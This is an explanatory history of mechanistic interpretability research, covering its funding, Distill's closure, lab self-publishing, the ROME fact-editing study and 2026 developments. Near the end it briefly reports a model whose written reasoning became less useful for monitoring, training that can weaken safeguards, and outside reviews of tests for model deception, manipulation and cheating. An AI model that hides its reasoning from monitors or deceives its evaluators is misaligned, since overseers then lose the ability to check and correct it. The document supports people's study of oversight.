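### Money and the safety motive

There is some evidence that donors worried about AI catastrophe turned interpretability into a safety subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities connected with effective altruism had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. They argue that the money and the social life around it encouraged language researchers to adopt that label for work they were already doing. Many newcomers came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk which better understanding could reduce. The MATS training programme was one of their main routes into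 the field, and Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants for it, including the one to Conjecture, totalled about $5 million.

Interpretability research began long before anyone paid for it on grounds of AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the study of networks' internal mechanisms back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986 and Jeffrey Elman in 1991. Language researchers had their own interpretability workshop by 2018. Olah has said his interest started with the puzzle of how networks do things that nobody knows how to program. Google paid for years of interpretability research for reasons other than AI safety.

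Interpretability was linked to safety before the funding of 2021 and 2022. OpenAI had put the Clarity team in its safety branch by April 2019, and Olah already hoped to audit models for hidden flaws. Researchers also influenced the people around the funders. In November 2021, Paul Christiano, who advised Redwood, wrote in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* that he was significantly more interested in mechanistic interpretability, and more optimistic about it, than he had been four years earlier, and he gave Olah much of the credit. Olah had written the interpretability part of the call that Christiano was commenting on, so the funder was taking its direction on this subject from a researcher.

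Funding mattered mainly for how many people worked on interpretability and where they worked. Redwood and Conjecture would probably not have had interpretability teams without backers who cared about alignment, and Anthropic could not have trained its own large models on academic grants. Redwood and Conjecture had both stopped working on interpretability by mid-2023, but the donors stayed interested. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research, including work on making models more transparent.

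## Distill's closure and publication by the labs themselves

Before 2021, Chris Olah and his colleagues at Google and OpenAI published most of their best-known interpretability work in Distill, a peer-reviewed online machine learning journal. Its editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021. Five months later, Anthropic published its first interpretability papers on a website of its own. Many of the people who wrote for Distill already worked at labs, so the main change was that a lab, rather than a journal's editors and reviewers, now decided whether an article was good enough to publish.

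### A journal of interactive articles

Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, were the founding editors, according to *Distill*, Y Combinator's 2017 announcement of the journal's launch. Arvind Satyanarayan, a data visualization researcher, joined them in 2018. The editors were volunteers with other jobs.

Each Distill article was a web page, so it could include interactive diagrams and notebooks that reran an experiment in the browser. This suited interpretability, where much of the evidence about a neuron consists of pictures. The journal also accepted unusual subjects, and invited a "thread" of short articles on the circuits of a single image classifier, with comments by experts in neighbouring fields. A paper on ten curve neurons would probably have been too narrow for an ordinary conference.

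Distill told authors that an article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. An editor first spent one to four weeks deciding whether a submission was suitable, and outside reviewers then took one to three months. Distill published the reviews with each article, and readers could keep raising problems afterward. Articles had permanent identifiers and appeared in Google Scholar, so researchers could cite them like any other paper.

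Distill's archive contains 30 articles, excluding two editorial notices and counting each thread as one article. Ten are about interpretability, a fairly generous count that includes tools for visualizing networks. At least one of Olah, Carter and Satyanarayan co-wrote 13 of the 30, including seven of the ten on interpretability. ML Anthology's *Distill 2021*, which counts the articles in a thread separately, lists ten papers from the journal's last year. Olah co-wrote all six of those about interpretability.

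Distill's editors could not handle their own papers and had to bring in an acting editor who was not close to the authors. Even so, Distill was the field's main reviewed outlet and depended heavily on the people who ran it, so leaving it meant giving up less independent judgement than leaving an ordinary journal would have.

### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite, as it since has. The editors gave several reasons.

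Distill's editors were exhausted. On some early articles, they had spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and the writing, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. Several volunteers had burned out, and reviews had become slow.

Helping authors also put Distill's editors in an awkward position, because an editor who had coached an author then had to accept or reject the result. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which would have been fair credit but would have made the editors judges of their own papers. Critics already saw the editors' own articles as a kind of corruption. The editors had held back several such articles, although they thought readers would have valued them.

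The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose, which was to make interactive articles count as real publications and so help their authors' careers. After four years they concluded that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even when it was published in a journal. The real obstacle was that few people had both the scientific and design skills, or the time, to make such articles. The editors considered handing Distill to someone else but wanted to preserve its unusual character, and they worried that a half-hearted version would discourage others from starting something better.

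Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the notice. It does not mention Anthropic, which had announced its founding about five weeks earlier with Olah on its staff. They recommended self-publication for most papers, whoever wrote them, and gave as an example to follow the researcher David Ha, who put individual projects on their own websites.

The editors' complaints also predated Anthropic by years. Distill (2018) reported in August that mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article, that editors were far over capacity, and that acting as both mentor and judge was paralysing them. They had received 59 submissions for that year's prize but had not managed to award it. They ended the formal mentoring policy then, but described the same problems three years later. Olah's new job may have left him with less time for Distill, though that is a guess.

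### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic started the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021 with its mathematical framework, some exercises, rough video talks and a description of its software. On the thread's home page, the researchers wrote that they would previously have submitted to Distill, but with the journal on hiatus they were following Ha's example.

The hiatus partly explains the website, but there is no evidence that plans for the website caused the hiatus. Anthropic could have submitted its papers to a conference, but its researchers wanted interactive articles, which conferences did not publish. Olah had also helped write the notice that closed the journal, so the decision was not simply imposed on his team. The hiatus did not cut short the original Circuits series. Its last articles had come out in April, and the editors explicitly allowed existing threads to continue.

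Anthropic's Thread differs from what the editors had recommended in that it is a permanent site for one company's research, although the Thread's founders left room for collaborations with other institutions. The editors had valued Distill as neutral ground, because an article on one organisation's blog can look as if it belongs mainly to that organisation, which may put off co-authors from elsewhere. To avoid this, they suggested a separate website for each project.

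### Who checks the work

Interpretability researchers used several other outlets in 2021 and 2022, including the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and arXiv, a public archive where scientists post papers before or instead of formal review.

| Channel | Who checks the work beforehand | Time to appear | Who can cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill, until 2021 | An editor and outside reviewers | About one to four months | Anyone |
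| Anthropic's site | Colleagues, and invited outsiders for some papers | As soon as the team is ready | Anyone, though some of the models and code are private |
| Alignment Forum | Nobody has to; readers comment afterwards | Usually the same day | Anyone, though academics may give it less weight |
| arXiv | Moderators, who screen papers but do not review them | Usually days | Anyone |
| Conferences | Outside reviewers, usually anonymous | Several months | Anyone, with the most academic credit |
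| Conjecture's default | Colleagues, who look for dangerous information | Possibly never | Outsiders, only if the company releases it |

Researchers often used more than one channel for the same idea. Conjecture's sparse autoencoder post appeared on the Alignment Forum in December 2022, and in 2023 Anthropic's team thanked its authors for helpful comments. Lee Sharkey's later paper on the method did not appear at a conference until 2024. Several groups were already using sparse autoencoders by then, so formal review came too late to influence their decision to adopt them.

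Researchers still cited self-published work. Anthropic ends its papers with a suggested citation that lists the Thread as the journal. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a 2024 conference paper, builds on the earlier work on induction heads and studies why a model forms more than one. This supports the Distill editors' view that good work would be taken seriously without a journal, at least among researchers in the same field, though it is weaker evidence about hiring committees.

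A website also lets a team publish results too small for a paper. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat its contents like a few minutes of a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Scientists who fear that a rival will publish first often keep such results to themselves. One reader of Conjecture's 2022 retrospective called the effect of this fear on scientific discussion "pretty crippling".

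### Conjecture's non-disclosure by default

Conjecture was much more restrictive about publishing. When it launched in April 2022, it named the Alignment Forum as its main outlet but said it would publish nothing without an internal review for "infohazards", meaning information that could do harm if it spread. It worried mainly about research that might help others build powerful AI sooner.

That July, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) set out detailed rules for three levels of disclosure. Only people on a list of names could know about a secret project, and anyone who deliberately leaked one would lose their job. Other staff would learn about it only if they needed to. People could say they were working on a secret project, but nothing more. If an outsider asked directly, staff were supposed to admit that a policy prevented them from answering and explain why it existed.

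The founders had found such information difficult to handle at EleutherAI, which worked in the open. They were willing to publish, but they thought that keeping results private by default would make them consider the long-term effects of each result while they could still withhold it. A team that published by default might notice the danger only afterward, when it could do little about it.

The policy's obvious drawback is that outsiders cannot tell a team with dangerous discoveries from one with no discoveries. This made Conjecture harder to judge in 2023, when critics were assessing it by its published research. Even the work it released could be hard to check because its code was proprietary.

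Conjecture published the policy partly to encourage others to adopt similar ones. It later said that many people had supported the idea in conversation but no other organisation had publicly committed to it. Anthropic decides what to publish case by case, weighing the benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up AI development, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

### What outside researchers found

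Anthropic borrowed one practice from Distill, which had experimented with publishing other researchers' comments alongside an article. For some of its papers, Anthropic invited outside researchers to replicate the work and published their results below the text. "Toy Models of Superposition," from September 2022, is a good test of whether this practice can replace formal review.

The simplest network in that study has to squeeze two features, with strengths x₁ and x₂, into a single number h and then recover them:

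h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

x̂₁ = max(0, w₁h) and x̂₂ = max(0, w₂h)

Anthropic's researchers had described two solutions. The network can keep one feature and ignore the other, or it can give them opposite weights, such as 1 and −1. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, calculated the network's average error exactly for this case and found a third, in which both weights are about 1/√2. The network then returns the average of the two strengths for both features. An invented example shows when this helps:

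| True strengths | Recovered with weights 1 and −1 | Recovered with both weights 1/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.7 |

Opposite weights work perfectly when only one feature is present, but badly when both are. Averaging is better if the features are often present together and both matter. Anthropic's researchers replied that they had not realised this could be a solution unless the features were correlated. McGrath's calculation also accounted for a blurred region in one of their diagrams.

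Other commenters came from organisations with their own interpretability researchers. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced several of the main plots with little trouble. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood did the same, and reported that the results looked quite different when the network used another activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output.

Conference reviewers seldom do this much, because they have several papers to read and little to gain from rerunning an experiment. The Distill editors had made the same argument in 2021, when they wrote that reviewers would work far harder on a paper they thought mattered. They had an interest in saying so, but the response to the superposition study supports their claim. Publishing on a website also let the team easily add the new findings to the original article, as it did with the correction to its first paper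 after the software bug.

One objection to this form of review is that Anthropic chose the commenters. Most had already discussed the early results with the team, and none could stop the paper from being published. A researcher who thought the whole approach misguided was unlikely to be invited. The comments on the superposition study largely confirm it or build on it. This may be because the study was right, but the comments would likely be similar if the team had asked only sympathetic readers.

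Claims about toy networks are also unusually easy to check, since anyone can train such a network in minutes. Adam Scherlis of Redwood checked the earlier study of induction heads by replacing the attention of individual heads in small transformers with idealised versions. For the first-layer head, which attends to the previous token, the replacement recovered 99% of the performance the model lost when he removed the head. A simple description of the induction head recovered about 65% and a slightly richer one about 75%, so the basic account was right but incomplete. Neither Scherlis nor a conference reviewer could have run the same test on Anthropic's larger, private models.

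Formal review also makes authors respond to people outside their own circle. A reviewer from language research could have insisted on a comparison with that field's existing methods before publication. Anthropic's researchers discussed earlier studies of attention heads in their first paper, but acknowledged that they could not do justice to the wider literature on BERT. Invited replication seems better than ordinary review at checking whether a result is correct, but worse at judging whether it is new or important.

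### How the teams publish now

Anthropic still publishes on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In July 2026 it posted a study of a small set of internal representations that Claude can report on and control. DeepMind's team posts much of its strategy and some of its results on the Alignment Forum and also writes conventional papers. OpenAI published its work on weight-sparse transformers as a paper.

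Replication has become more organised. After Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues repeated and extended it in a joint project by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. They published the results on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* tests the method on a task that earlier researchers had partly explained, in which a model reads that something "lasted from the year 1732 to 17" and has to supply a later year. Goodfire could therefore compare the method's answer with an independent one.

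## Concentration in labs and dispersion outside them

In 2022, AI labs probably employed only a minority of the people studying the internals of language models. But they wrote most of the papers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability read first, and outsiders could not look inside the most capable models. A few labs can dominate employment, influential research or access to models without dominating the other two. For example, a university group can write an influential paper about a small public model, and a lab can keep its best model to itself without hiring many people to study it.

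### Where people worked

In August 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published an overview of technical alignment research that included staffing estimates. A member of DeepMind's alignment group supplied the figure for its two teams.

| Organisation | Estimated technical staff | Evidence about interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 35 | Seven core contributors to its December 2021 paper |
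| DeepMind's two alignment teams | 20–25 full-time equivalents | One of seven projects on the Alignment team |
| Conjecture | About 20 | 11 authors of the polytope study, including the three founders |
| Redwood Research | 12–15 | One of two main lines of research |

The staff figures add up to about 90 people, but they cover whole organisations or teams, including many people who worked on other things. At Anthropic, the seven core contributors were 28% of the paper's 25 authors. The same share of the roughly 90 people would be about 25, though this is a crude estimate and Conjecture's share was probably higher.

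No comparable headcount exists for universities, but authorship gives a rough idea. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers nearly 59,000 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of human language by computer. Of these, 72% had only academic authors and 3% had only industry authors. BlackboxNLP, the NLP researchers' workshop on interpretability, quickly became one of the field's most popular workshops, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added an interpretability track to its main conference.

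The 72% figure covers all of NLP over 25 years, and industry's share has grown since 2016, so it may not describe interpretability in 2022 very well. Still, a few dozen people at four organisations were probably a small part of everyone who looked inside language models, though they were a much larger part of those who called their work mechanistic.

### Counting the papers

One measure of influence is what an expert told beginners to read. In October 2022, Nanda ranked his recommendations in four tiers in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. The top three tiers include 12 works from 2021 and 2022, not counting papers he added later or the Circuits articles he recommended only as a group.

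For comparison, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, discuss ten other studies from the same two years in their review of related work. These are mostly academic papers on probing language models, testing what they know, and editing it. Sorting each paper by where its first author worked gives this result:

| First author's affiliation | Nanda's 12 | With the ten added |
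|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 5 |
| OpenAI or Google | 3 | 3 |
| Redwood Research | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2 | 12 |
| **Share from companies** | **67%** | **36%** |

Companies therefore wrote two-thirds of the works on the mechanistic list but only about a third of those on the broader one. Each list reflects who made it. Nanda had recently worked at Anthropic, considered Olah by far the best interpretability researcher in the world, and was "pretty meh" about most academic interpretability work. Meng and colleagues were academics reviewing the papers closest to their own.

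A count of first authors also leaves out the company co-authors on some of the university papers. Counting every author would make Anthropic look far more dominant, because its framework paper lists 25 people, while the paper by Meng and colleagues lists four.

### Finding where GPT stores a fact

Nanda called the study by Meng and colleagues, one of the two university papers on his list, a strong contender for his favourite interpretability paper not by Olah. Kevin Meng and Alex Andonian worked at MIT, David Bau at Northeastern University in Boston, and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Israel. They studied GPT-2 XL, a public model with 1.5 billion parameters, and repeated some experiments on EleutherAI's GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Their funders included Open Philanthropy and DARPA, the American military's research agency.

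The team wanted to know which parts of a model recall a fact, such as the city the Space Needle is in. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its internal activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
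3. **Restored run.** They add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token, and let the model carry on from there.

The effect of that activation is

effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

where P is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state of the model at the 15th layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. The layers of ordinary neurons did most of the work at this position, with a peak effect of 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention.

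Meng and colleagues concluded that neurons in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in later layers then carries this information to the end of the sentence. Their work addressed a gap in Anthropic's first transformer paper, which had covered attention but not neurons.

### Changing the fact

The team tested this account by trying to move the Space Needle to Paris. They treated one table of weights, W, in a middle layer as a memory. A list of numbers that identifies the subject, called a key, goes in, and a list that represents facts about it, called a value, comes out. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), finds a new value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the weights so that the subject's key k\* produces it:

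new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. C, which the team estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys the layer normally receives and helps limit damage to other memories.

As an invented example, suppose each list has two numbers, C has no effect, and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). Its value should change from (2, 1) to (0, 3), a difference of (−2, 2). A subject with the key (0, 1) doesn't overlap with the Space Needle, so its value stays the same. A subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps, so its value shifts by 0.6 × (−2, 2) = (−1.2, 1.2). An edit is therefore most likely to spoil facts about similar subjects.

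Earlier tests mostly checked unrelated facts, so the team built a harder one with 21,919 false statements. It checks whether the model prefers the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether it keeps the right answers for similar subjects. On 7,500 of these statements, GPT-2 XL passed the following percentages:

| Method | New answer | Reworded question | Similar subjects |
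|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary retraining of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Retraining with a limit on the changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary retraining made the model wrongly give the new answer for other subjects too, and limiting the changes made it fail when the wording changed. ROME largely avoided both problems. After the team used it to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. Fifteen volunteers found the ROME-edited model's text more consistent with the new fact than text from the model retrained with limited changes, though somewhat less fluent.

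ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris can still name it when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and developed a separate method, MEMIT, for editing many facts at once.

### How well the result held up

ROME worked best at about the layers and token that causal tracing had picked out, which the team took as confirmation that the model stores facts there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Been Kim and her co-authors, challenged this reasoning by finding that knowing where a fact is stored did not predict which edits would succeed. A successful edit in the predicted place does not rule out that an edit elsewhere would also work, or work better.

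Other critics tested the edits themselves. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual tests with more realistic ones, and in one comparison ROME's score fell from 0.96 to 0.74. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) pointed out that the usual tests include no negative examples, such as questions with "not" in them, so a model could pass by learning a shortcut to the new answer rather than the meaning of the new fact. Tests that included such examples showed that even the leading methods often relied on shortcuts.

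Editing may also leave the old fact in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reversed many ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL by switching off the same set of weights. In *Beyond Update Counts* (2026), ROME established the new fact in only 42% of cases on one set of questions, and MEMIT in 58%. Both methods also failed the test of whether other facts stayed unchanged.

Causal tracing, the method for finding important activations, has lasted better than the editing method. In 2022 Nanda was already advising readers to study the tracing closely and skim the editing. Redwood used a related method, path patching, to find its circuit in GPT-2 small, and DeepMind worked on a faster version for larger models.

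### The dispute over "mechanistic"

The study by Meng and colleagues is also hard to classify. Nanda counted the tracing technique as mechanistic interpretability but not ROME itself, which Saphra and Wiegreffe give as an example of how confused the term had become. They distinguish four senses of "mechanistic", which give different answers for the Meng study and for LIME, the feature attribution method that explained the guitar picture:

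| Sense | What it covers | Meng study | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Causal accounts of what happens inside a model | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any description of a model's internals | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that grew up around the Circuits research and AI safety | No | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes |

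Some researchers want a stricter technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, one that requires a complete causal path from input to output. That definition would exclude most early mechanistic work, including research on induction heads, which explains one step in a longer process. Nanda told AXRP in February 2023 that defining the field was "an annoyingly fuzzy question". In a guide he wrote a few months earlier, he said the field felt distinct from other interpretability research in its culture and taste.

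The narrow cultural sense caused the most resentment, because researchers could do similar work for years without anyone calling it mechanistic. Until mid-2023, the newer community shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers did not know it existed. The newcomers may have assumed that NLP researchers were not interested because they did not post on these forums.

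NLP researchers complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, after mechanistic papers began to appear at academic conferences. Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP and co-author of the ROME study, wrote that one paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years, including direct precedents. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Some earlier work had clearly been forgotten. Nanda credited the technique of swapping activations to Meng and colleagues, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020, and Meng and colleagues cited one of them. NLP researchers had also been studying sparse representations since at least 2018, five years before Anthropic's work made sparse autoencoders popular.

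In his reading list, Nanda acknowledged that he might be overconfident. He suggested skimming a survey of academic methods partly to check whether he had missed "a ton of useful insights". When a reader asked why he did not count the survey's methods as mechanistic, he admitted he had barely skimmed it. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, he conceded that mechanistic researchers were submitting to general machine learning conferences but still neglecting specialised NLP ones.

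The complaint seems fair about methods and citations, but the newer results were still original. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the NLP side, say the research on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of attention by explaining how pairs of heads work together. They also credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular, and say many NLP researchers adopted its label. A year later, however, *Unboxing the Black Box* reported that academics had not widely taken up the term.

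### How the work spread

Outsiders needed models whose internals they could inspect. GPT-2 was enough for both the circuit that Redwood found and ROME. Outsiders also needed software, because Anthropic had not released Garcon. In 2022 Nanda was writing EasyTransformer, later renamed TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and changing the activations of small public models. Unlike Garcon, it could not handle a model spread over many machines, but few beginners had such a model.

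Written guides helped people who had no supervisor. Between October and December 2022, Nanda published a list of what to learn first, video walkthroughs of the main papers, and a glossary. About two years later, he replaced his reading list with *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* and wrote that there were now so many papers that newcomers could find the field intimidating.

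Training programmes such as MATS, which started in 2021, and Redwood's REMIX gave some of these newcomers mentors and colleagues. The programmes spread the labs' skills and often the labs' research questions. After Anthropic published its sparse autoencoder results in 2023, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, EleutherAI and elsewhere quickly published follow-up papers.

People who left the labs took their knowledge with them. The author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) indicates where researchers had ended up. Five worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind and six at Apollo Research, the London organisation that Sharkey joined after Conjecture. Others worked at nonprofits, startups and universities, including Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. William Saunders, who had managed interpretability research at OpenAI, was at METR. Because the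 paper was meant to represent a whole field, there was reason to recruit authors widely, so the list is better evidence of the range of organisations involved than of how many people each employed.

### Labs, startups and universities in 2026

Goodfire is the clearest case of interpretability becoming a business outside the large labs. Eric Ho, Daniel Balsam and Tom McGrath, formerly of DeepMind, founded it in 2024, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. In 2026 it announced a $150 million funding round, more than Anthropic raised in its first round in 2021. It studies language models as well as models used in biology and robotics. Goodfire says its staff include founding members of interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

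The company is not fully independent of the labs. Anthropic is one of its investors, and OpenAI considered buying the company at a price The Information put at more than $5 billion. The purchase would have brought Nick Cammarata and others who had left large labs back into one.

Outsiders can now also study how training changes a model. In September, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) described how Goodfire had used the institute's open tools for the later stages of training to trace unwanted behaviour. One of these stages trains the model on examples of better and worse answers, which can weaken a safeguard or strengthen a habit that nobody thought to test for. To find the cause, researchers need the training examples and methods as well as the finished weights, but most developers of open-weight models release only the weights.

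Anthropic shares more than it did in 2021. In October 2026 it described a project by Kola Ayonrinde, a member of its fellowship programme, to improve a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The original tool averages over many positions in a text, some of which contribute mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. It also uses an improvement posted earlier on the forum LessWrong. Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey released the code and a public demonstration on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore build on the method, though they can't apply it to Claude.

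Access to the most capable models is still the most concentrated part of the field, and it may matter more now than in 2022. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, people who can read its activations have a larger advantage over people who can read only its text.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of the company's models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and publication.

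Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of the promise. Six weeks may be enough to find flaws in a set of tests, but interpretability work can take longer, as when Clarity spent months on ten neurons.
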